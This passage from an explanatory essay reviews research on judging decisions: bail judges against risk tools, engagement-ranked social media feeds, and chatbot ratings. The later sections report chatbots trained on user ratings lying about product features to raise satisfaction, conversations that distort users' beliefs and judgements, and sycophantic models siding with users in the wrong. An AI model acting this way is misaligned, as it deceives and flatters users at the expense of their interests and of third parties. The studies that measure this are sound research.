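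Agreement can mislead an evaluator too. If the worker and the tool both expect a foster placement, and the child is then placed, the evaluator will record appropriate reliance even if the child was never in danger. The four-way count of reliance has this weakness whenever a proxy determines which answers are "right".

A worker can still be mistaken when the tool's target is wrong. For example, a tool that predicts foster placement may pick up serious neglect that the worker missed. To tell a mistake from a difference in values, someone has to find out whether the worker doubted the prediction or thought the tool was predicting the wrong thing. Otherwise, an agency may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing. Laboratory studies reveal little about this problem because many of them use tasks such as estimating house prices, where everyone agrees on what the right answer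 is.

Statistical corrections can help once an agency knows what it wants to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that accounts for both a faulty proxy and the effects of past decisions. Earlier methods dealt with one or the other.

### Could any values explain the choices?

Judges rarely write down their payoff functions, so researchers can't check decisions against them. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks instead whether any payoff function in a broad class, together with accurate beliefs about risk, could have led to a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge has made systematic mistakes under every payoff function in that class.

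If a judge thinks the same mistake would be equally bad whichever defendant in a group it involved, the judge should release those whose risk of missing a hearing is below some threshold and jail those above it. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, a judge released some with long records of missed hearings, and 45% of those released missed another. The judge also jailed some with clean records, of whom at most 30% would have missed a hearing. The releases make sense only if the threshold is at least 45%, and the detentions only if it is at most 30%, so no single threshold can justify both.

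Even if the judge learned something useful in the courtroom, the people the judge released still missed hearings 45% of the time, and the judge could have done better by releasing more of the people with clean records instead.

In New York, the test had four steps:

1. Decide which traits of a defendant may affect the judge's payoffs, such as race and age. Other facts, such as previous missed hearings, may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.
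2. Divide defendants who share those traits into ten groups by predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges released.
3. For each group, work out how often the people this judge released missed a hearing, and the highest rate at which those the judge jailed could have done so. The second figure comes from comparison with lenient judges, as in the example of the 100 defendants.
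4. Check whether people released from the riskier half missed hearings more often than people jailed from the safer half could have.

Rambachan applied this test to the 25 busiest of 265 judges. Those 25 decided about 243,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. One or two of them may fail by chance, so the table also gives the number who failed under a stricter standard, which keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge to 5%.

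| Traits that may affect a judge's payoffs | Judges who failed | Judges who failed the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The often-quoted finding that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes comes from the 5 of 25 in the third row. It covers only the busiest judges, not all 265, and it is a minimum because judges who passed may still have made mistakes that the test can't detect.

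The test allows each judge to weigh needless detention against a missed hearing in any proportion, and to use a different proportion for each combination of the listed traits. Kleinberg and his co-authors had pooled the judges' decisions, which Rambachan says requires assuming that all the judges had the same payoffs and equally good private information.

Other assumptions are more restrictive. A judge who is lenient towards parents of small children could fail the test without misjudging any risks, because parenthood isn't on the list. The comparison with lenient judges also requires the court to assign cases nearly at random. Rambachan's checks supported this for defendants as a whole, but not for young Black defendants. The results were similar when Rambachan counted re-arrests as well as missed hearings, so the uncertainty about the judges' legal aim probably doesn't explain them.

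The judges who failed went most clearly wrong with defendants at the two extremes of predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. Rambachan compared the worst results consistent with the data. By that measure, letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases would do at least as well as these judges, and up to 20% better, however a policymaker weighed the two errors. Letting the algorithm decide every case could improve results or worsen them by up to 25%, depending on the weights. In the middle of the range, the judges' decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs, and the judges may have had information that the algorithm lacked.

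### A randomised trial of a risk score

A trial can show whether advice improves decisions without first establishing why people reject it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial, which they had run in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, a judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases a person without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turned the scores into a recommendation based partly on how much misbehaviour the county was willing to tolerate. A judge could therefore accept all three scores and still disagree with the recommendation.

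The researchers chose at random whether the judge would see the recommendation. They calculated a recommendation in every case, so they could also count how often the judge's decision matched one the judge hadn't seen.

| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
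| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. To find out whether it also improved decisions, the researchers had to compare harmful releases, in which someone gets a signature bond and then misbehaves, with needless cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how showing the recommendation changes the number of needless cash bails, even though nobody knows the total. Suppose that when the recommendation is hidden, 60 of every 100 people get signature bonds and then behave well, and when it is shown, 57 do. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so showing the recommendation must have led to about 3 more needless cash bails per 100 people.

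Ben-Michael and colleagues combined the errors in a single cost:

cost = share of harmful releases + k × share of needless cash bails

Here k is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a harmful release. When k is 1, this measure is the ordinary error rate. The judge agreed with the tool more often when shown its recommendation, but showing it made no detectable difference to the error rate or to either kind of error.

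They also compared the judge with the tool acting alone. The trial never let the tool decide, so they could calculate only a range for its error rates. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail. Whether that made it worse overall depended on k. The judge alone was clearly better when k was at least 1.63 for missed hearings, or at least 0.35 for new violent crimes. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so by that measure nearly all of the tool's extra cash bail was needless.

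Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a missed hearing should prefer the judge to the tool, while someone who thinks it is half as bad can't draw a conclusion from these data. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data didn't clearly favour the tool at any of them.

They also gave Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, the same facts about each defendant. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. But they told it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold, so it had to choose its own. Newer models might choose differently, but with the same instructions they would also have to set their own threshold.

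These results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision also contains a value judgement. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if that person would also have misbehaved after paying bail. Someone who thinks bail is justified only when it prevents misbehaviour would need a different count, which requires stronger assumptions.

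Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. An analysis of 22 observational studies found 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending with risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

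### Telling people how they will be scored

An experimenter can tell participants how their choices will be scored, but nobody can tell a judge in a real court how to value the possible results of a decision. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show that choices were flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best answer from what the researchers provided. Participants therefore need to know the score for each combination of action and outcome, and have enough information to work out the probability of each outcome.

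One of their examples is an experiment on booking flights that might be delayed. Under one scoring rule, booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If the probability of a delay is p, booking is the better choice when

0.5(1 − p) − p > −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p

which means when p is below about 36%. Under another rule, either kind of mistake costs $0.50, and booking is better whenever p is below 50%. If the AI system correctly reports a 40% chance of delay, the right choice is to stay home under one rule and to book under the other. A researcher who hides the rule and then reports that participants "over-relied" on the AI may be measuring how well they guessed it.

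Knowing the rule isn't enough either. In another version of the experiment, participants know the scores and see "the model's confidence in its prediction", but aren't told how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure means, so they still can't work out the probability of a delay.

Only 7 of the 39 studies in the survey (18%) met this standard in every condition, and another 3 met it in some. Also, just 7 of the 39 judged participants by the same rule used to pay them. The other studies may still show that one version of an AI system led to more accurate answers than another, but not that the people who gave wrong answers chose badly.

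Hullman and her co-authors also recommend asking participants for probabilities as well as choices. A court could similarly have judges record their estimate of the risk before they decide. The judge who cares about youth would write 40% and release the defendant, while the judge impressed by his clothes would write 10%. After a few hundred cases, the court could check the estimates against what happened to the people released. Judges who wanted to justify a release could report a lower risk than they believed, so the court would need to reward accurate estimates or at least not punish honest ones.

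### When "different values" becomes an excuse

If evaluators accept any values as an explanation, they will never find a mistake. Rambachan proves that if every recorded trait may affect a judge's payoffs, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs, provided the judge could have had useful private information. For example, if a judge jailed everyone with a clean record and released everyone with a long one, an evaluator could still say that the judge placed an unusual value on clean records.

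Asking people for their reasons is of limited help, because someone who sincerely cites a value may not have acted on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, such as criminal history and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges.

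A judge's decisions can reflect real values that a court should not accept. Rambachan's test lets payoffs depend on race, so a judge who predicted risk correctly but knowingly jailed Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants could pass it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from judges treating people with the same risk of misconduct differently. The law gives judges no authority to do this, whether the cause was prejudice or mistaken beliefs about risk.

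Some of an official's overrides can be defensible and others indefensible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from a risk tool's advice partly based on defendants' age, marital status and employment. Those departures tended towards leniency, and a court might well defend some of them. But judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences. An evaluator who judged all the departures together would have to either excuse the racial difference as a matter of judicial values or condemn leniency towards young defendants as well.

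Extra evidence can sometimes separate good judgement from error. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release, and found that some of them did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers then collected information from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. It is hard to think of a value that would justify jailing someone for living in another state, so these judges probably expected such defendants to flee and were wrong.

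If a court decides whether youth, employment or family ties should count before it examines any judge's decisions, it can treat the remaining patterns as possible errors and test them. This is harder to do after a judge has failed the test, because someone can always propose a value that fits the decisions.

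## Do clicks and viewing time show what people value?

Researchers can't simply infer judges' values from their decisions, because a judge who jails defendants for living in another state probably doesn't value doing so. Social media companies often do infer what their users value from what they do. When someone clicks on a post or keeps watching a video, the company counts it as something the person wanted to see.

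A social media feed makes many small recommendations a day. Users read, like, share or answer the posts it shows them, or scroll past. Companies call these responses, together with the time people spend, engagement. An algorithm typically predicts how a user will respond to each available post, then puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

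Revealed preferences are those that researchers infer from behaviour, and stated preferences are those that people report. Ranking by engagement treats revealed preferences as the user's values.

### The defence of engagement

In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended this approach at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He said his "basic assumption" was that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

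One reason to take behaviour seriously is that people can misreport what they want, because they don't know themselves well or would like to look good. Someone who tells a survey that they want more foreign news, but skips every article about it and watches football highlights each evening, may just prefer football. Their viewing is also stronger evidence because it takes an hour of their time, far more than ticking a box on a survey. For reasons like these, economists have usually trusted behaviour more than what people say. A company that replaced the football with foreign news would also be choosing the person's goal for them, like a GPS device that chose the driver's destination.

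Engagement data are also plentiful. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that people post about 400 million times a day on X (formerly Twitter) and that each user reads a few hundred of those posts. The company can record what users do with every post they see, even though it can't ask their opinion of each one.

Zuckerberg assumes that people use valuable things more. But a company that counts use as success needs the reverse to be true, that things people use more are valuable to them. Use could also rise because a product is addictive. When the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive, Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that he didn't think it applied.

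In a deposition in a separate case, Zuckerberg said that time spent was a major goal until some point in 2017 and that Meta has focused on other measures since (Fortune, 2026). Lanier showed the Los Angeles jury internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Researchers can test a proxy by comparing it with other evidence of what people value.

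### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues made such a comparison in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two lists separates the effect of the algorithm from users' choices about whom to follow, though the algorithm may have influenced those choices earlier.

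The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
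| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did, a clear improvement by the company's measure. Milli and colleagues found that, judged by users' stated preferences, the algorithm was barely better than the chronological feed overall and was worse at choosing political tweets.

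Ranking by stated preferences also has a drawback, because it can filter out the other political side. The researchers built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of the same 20 or so, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before, so users seem to have objected more to attacks on their own side than to hostility in general.

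A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the 20, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets also tied, because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided. A company could therefore serve the public somewhat better without overriding its users' answers.

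### Values and replies on X

Asking people about individual tweets shows which ones they want, but not why. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model trained on human judgements identified which of these values each post expressed.

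The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithm's "For You" feed, and compared the result with each person's priorities. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote what people cared about less.

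| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they thought the algorithm promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation between users' values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore fairly well established for Democrats, while for Republicans the algorithm's priorities were nearly unrelated to their own. Both groups thought the feed matched their values better than it did, so a company couldn't have found the problem by asking them whether it matched.

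The table also shows that what people follow, like and repost tends to fit what they say they care about, so the defenders of revealed preference are partly right. Replies are a less reliable guide, because people reply both to congratulate friends and to tell strangers they are wrong. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but the correlations for likes and reposts show the opposite.

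Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 1% chance of liking a post that insults their politics and a 3% chance of replying. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the scores are

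holiday photo: 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 27 = 0.235

insult: 0.01 × 1 + 0.03 × 27 = 0.82

The algorithm ranks the insult above the photo, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. If the user then replies angrily to the insult, the algorithm learns to show more insults. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats on X were more exposed to this loop because more of the popular posts expressed values that Republicans share.

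The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, that is about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that someone still needs to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported part of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a comment in which he wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. If that is right, X made its feed much less infuriating by changing how it weighted predicted replies, without asking anyone about their values.

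### Would people choose a different feed?

Someone who values caring most in life may still open X for the jokes, so a mismatch between a feed and a person's general values doesn't prove that the person wants a different feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether people want a different feed by letting them set the feed's values.

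They gave users of X a slider for each of Schwartz's values, running from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the system ranked posts by

score = Σ (user's weight on a value × post's score for that value)

Users often chose settings that fitted their general values. The researchers compared 188 of the resulting feeds with X's engagement ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, that means the rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% if the posts had been shuffled at random. The engagement ranking therefore barely predicted the order produced by the values users chose.

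The new order isn't necessarily better, because the formula ignores whether a post is interesting, true or from a friend. A dull post about kindness can outrank a good one about anything else. The main experiments also tested whether people could recognise the new feed, not whether they preferred it. In the first, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked posts by a single value, and the 141 participants picked out the right feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people used the sliders and were right 73% of the time when only one value was active and 62% when several were. People who select several values at once may therefore find it hard to tell whether the feed reflects them.

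People may still name worthy values because worthy answers sound good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by having people choose for someone else. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant designed a news feed for an invented person. These feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. Participants balanced accuracy and diversity against what the invented person would find relevant and entertaining, and didn't choose only serious news.

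People still preferred better news when they no longer had to describe themselves. But they were choosing in front of a researcher, and people may pick healthier things for others than they would for themselves. The study also excluded four people whose behaviour already matched what they said, so it can't show how common a mismatch is. Because the reader was invented, the study also couldn't test whether a real one would have read the feed.

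*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which real readers got recommendations based on either what they actually wanted to read or what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was more helpful and a better use of their time. The second kind also made them more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again.

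This is a problem for the simplest defence of engagement, because two kinds of revealed preference may conflict. A click shows what someone wants now, while coming back next month or paying for a subscription shows more about whether they found the service worthwhile. Companies may also have a commercial reason to look beyond the next click. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a platform. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that decisions that make money but harm people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run.

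### A feed for the public

A feed that suits each user might not be good for the public. People may be content to read attacks on their political opponents, as the one-sided feeds on Twitter suggest, but both sides have to live in the same country. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether different rankings could reduce affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own political side and dislike the other.

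Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the American presidential election of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned people to keep the platforms' usual rankings or to get one of five alternatives:

- Move up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
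- Do the same, and also move down insults, outrage and other toxic content.
- Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value.
- Add news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points. The researchers compare this with the gap's long-term growth of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth.

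The effect is small and not certain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But earlier experiments on X and Facebook found reductions of 2.1 and about 1 point, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The extension also couldn't change feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see a larger effect.

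The platforms would have had little reason to object. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X's usual ranking was apparently not the best available even for keeping people on the site. Users had more reason to object, because they reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.04 standard deviations. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own account of the results, the team suggests this may be because it hadn't tested the feeds enough with users, or because more news about the other side is "kind of a downer".

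The table compares three of these rankings with Twitter's engagement algorithm. The estimates of time spent are less certain for individual rankings than for the average.

| Ranking | Compared with | Platform: time spent | Users: what they reported | Public: hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's engagement algorithm | Newest tweets first | More | Wanted its tweets slightly more overall, but its political tweets less | More |
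| Added news | Usual ranking | Less on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Worse experiences | Less |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | Usual ranking | Less on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Worse experiences | No clear change |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | Usual ranking | Less on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | No clear change | Less |

Adding news to the feed would be a failure for Facebook, a success for X, a mild annoyance to users and a small gain for the public. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down is easier to defend, since it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did, without detectable harm to users. It would be sensible to look for more rankings like it before asking users to accept a worse feed for everyone else's benefit.

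Someone also had to decide that the public needed less polarisation. Part of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether dislike between parties leads to political violence or weakens support for democratic norms. If the public mainly wants to prevent violence, polarisation is only a proxy, and the experiment detected no change in people's support for partisan violence.

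## Do users' ratings show whether advice served them?

A company that doubts what clicks mean can ask people instead. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers, and developers use these ratings to measure success and to train their models. In one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people will like.

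Users usually rate advice before acting on it, so the rating is a forecast of how well the advice will turn out. They can judge some other answers immediately, such as whether a joke was funny. With advice, the adviser has also just had several minutes to influence the user's forecast.

Suppose two advisers talk to B, who values moderate mobility at 95. The first truthfully says that surgery succeeds 90% of the time and recommends medication, so B expects a payoff of 95. The second falsely claims that surgery succeeds 99% of the time and recommends it, so B expects 99. If B rates each adviser by the payoff B expects, the second gets the higher rating, even though the surgery is worth only 90 to B.

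### Training a chatbot to raise expectations

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, would call B's expectation of 99 a foresight value, which is the user's payoff averaged over what the user believes after the conversation. They contrast it with a hindsight value, which averages the same payoffs over the predictions of a model that simulates what happens next. For a single decision,

foresight value = Σ b(θ) × S(a, θ)

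hindsight value = Σ m(θ) × S(a, θ)

S(a, θ) is still the user's payoff from action a in state θ. b(θ) is the probability the user gives that state after talking to the adviser, and m(θ) is the probability the simulator gives it. An adviser can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the adviser can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better action.

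Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer had one requirement and needed to ask which products met it. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

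In one case the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop had suitable sets at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third at $1,010 with no resolution listed. The $1,438 set would score 1, and the $1,860 set would score 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860). A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation falsely said that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. The customer talks to the chatbot and chooses, the simulator works out whether the product meets the requirement, and then the customer rates the service. The table shows results for one of the chatbots, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

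| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average result was −0.71, which is possible only if at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

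In the third row, the researchers used the same small model as both the simulator and the chatbot they were training. This simulator predicted results less accurately, but training with it still removed most of the harm. A simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. RLHS bases rewards on simulated results because a system can manipulate forecasts, whereas MONA bases them on an overseer's forecasts because a system can manipulate later results.

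Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person used one of the chatbots to shop for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
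| Rating after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found a difference of 0.05 points between the chatbots' ratings, which could easily be due to chance. For the first chatbot, the researchers also detected no link between a participant's immediate rating and how well that person did. The ratings therefore could not have helped the company choose between the chatbots or find the customers whom the first one had misled.

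The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and participants chose from a few set questions and read prepared replies. During training, a larger language model supplied all the ratings, played the customers and served as the simulator. Its choice of shop matched the majority of people's in all ten scenarios the researchers compared, but those scenarios were simple.

A simulator can predict an outcome, but someone still has to decide how good it is. Liang and colleagues scored every unsuitable product −1, though a real customer might gladly accept a lower resolution to save $428. If a simulator predicts that B will have moderate mobility, a rater using the hospital's payoffs will score that outcome 0, while B will score it 95. The researchers acknowledge that people value the same outcome differently and suggest tailoring the simulated feedback to each user.

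Even in hindsight, users can't account for what they never find out. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with simulated results said that only the $950 machine had adjustable racks. The customer bought it, found the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain, although the payoff was 0.81 (770 / 950) instead of 1. Liang and colleagues also tested a version of the training in which the simulator revealed the facts about every product, but real customers seldom investigate the products they reject.

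### Ratings of real conversations

Nobody can look up whether someone should have left a partner the way a shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for other signs that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might have served people badly. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, value judgements are not authentically their own, or actions don't fit their values. This is a version of the user's standard, because it doesn't depend on someone else's idea of a good life.

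Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

- Reality distortion, as when a chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that relatives and the police are conspiring against them.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user asks whether a partner is a bad person and accepts the chatbot's verdict.
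- Action distortion, as when a user has the chatbot write each message to a romantic interest and sends it unchanged.

The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has similar power over a patient, who may be well served by it.

A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

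The researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

Ratings were much lower when a conversation contained signs that the user had actually acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. This difference is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often recognised these cases from users' expressions of regret, such as saying that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who say they regret following advice can be expected to rate it badly.

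The exception was users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Their ratings were still above average, but that is not evidence that the chatbot helped them. In the larger sample of conversations, some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret.

The study can't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Flagged conversations may also have been warmer or dealt with matters people cared about more. The pattern held within each subject area, so it doesn't arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than ones about software. But some users may want to hand over a decision, and it may be reasonable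 for them to do so.

Developers can avoid passing this bias on to their models. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the one it scored highest. A preference model is the part of RLHF that predicts which answers people will like, and this one had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. This kind of training neither amplified nor corrected the problem that the raw ratings suggest.

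### When the user is happy and someone else pays

When a user asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, the other person, who may be owed an apology, can't rate the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

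The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

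| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
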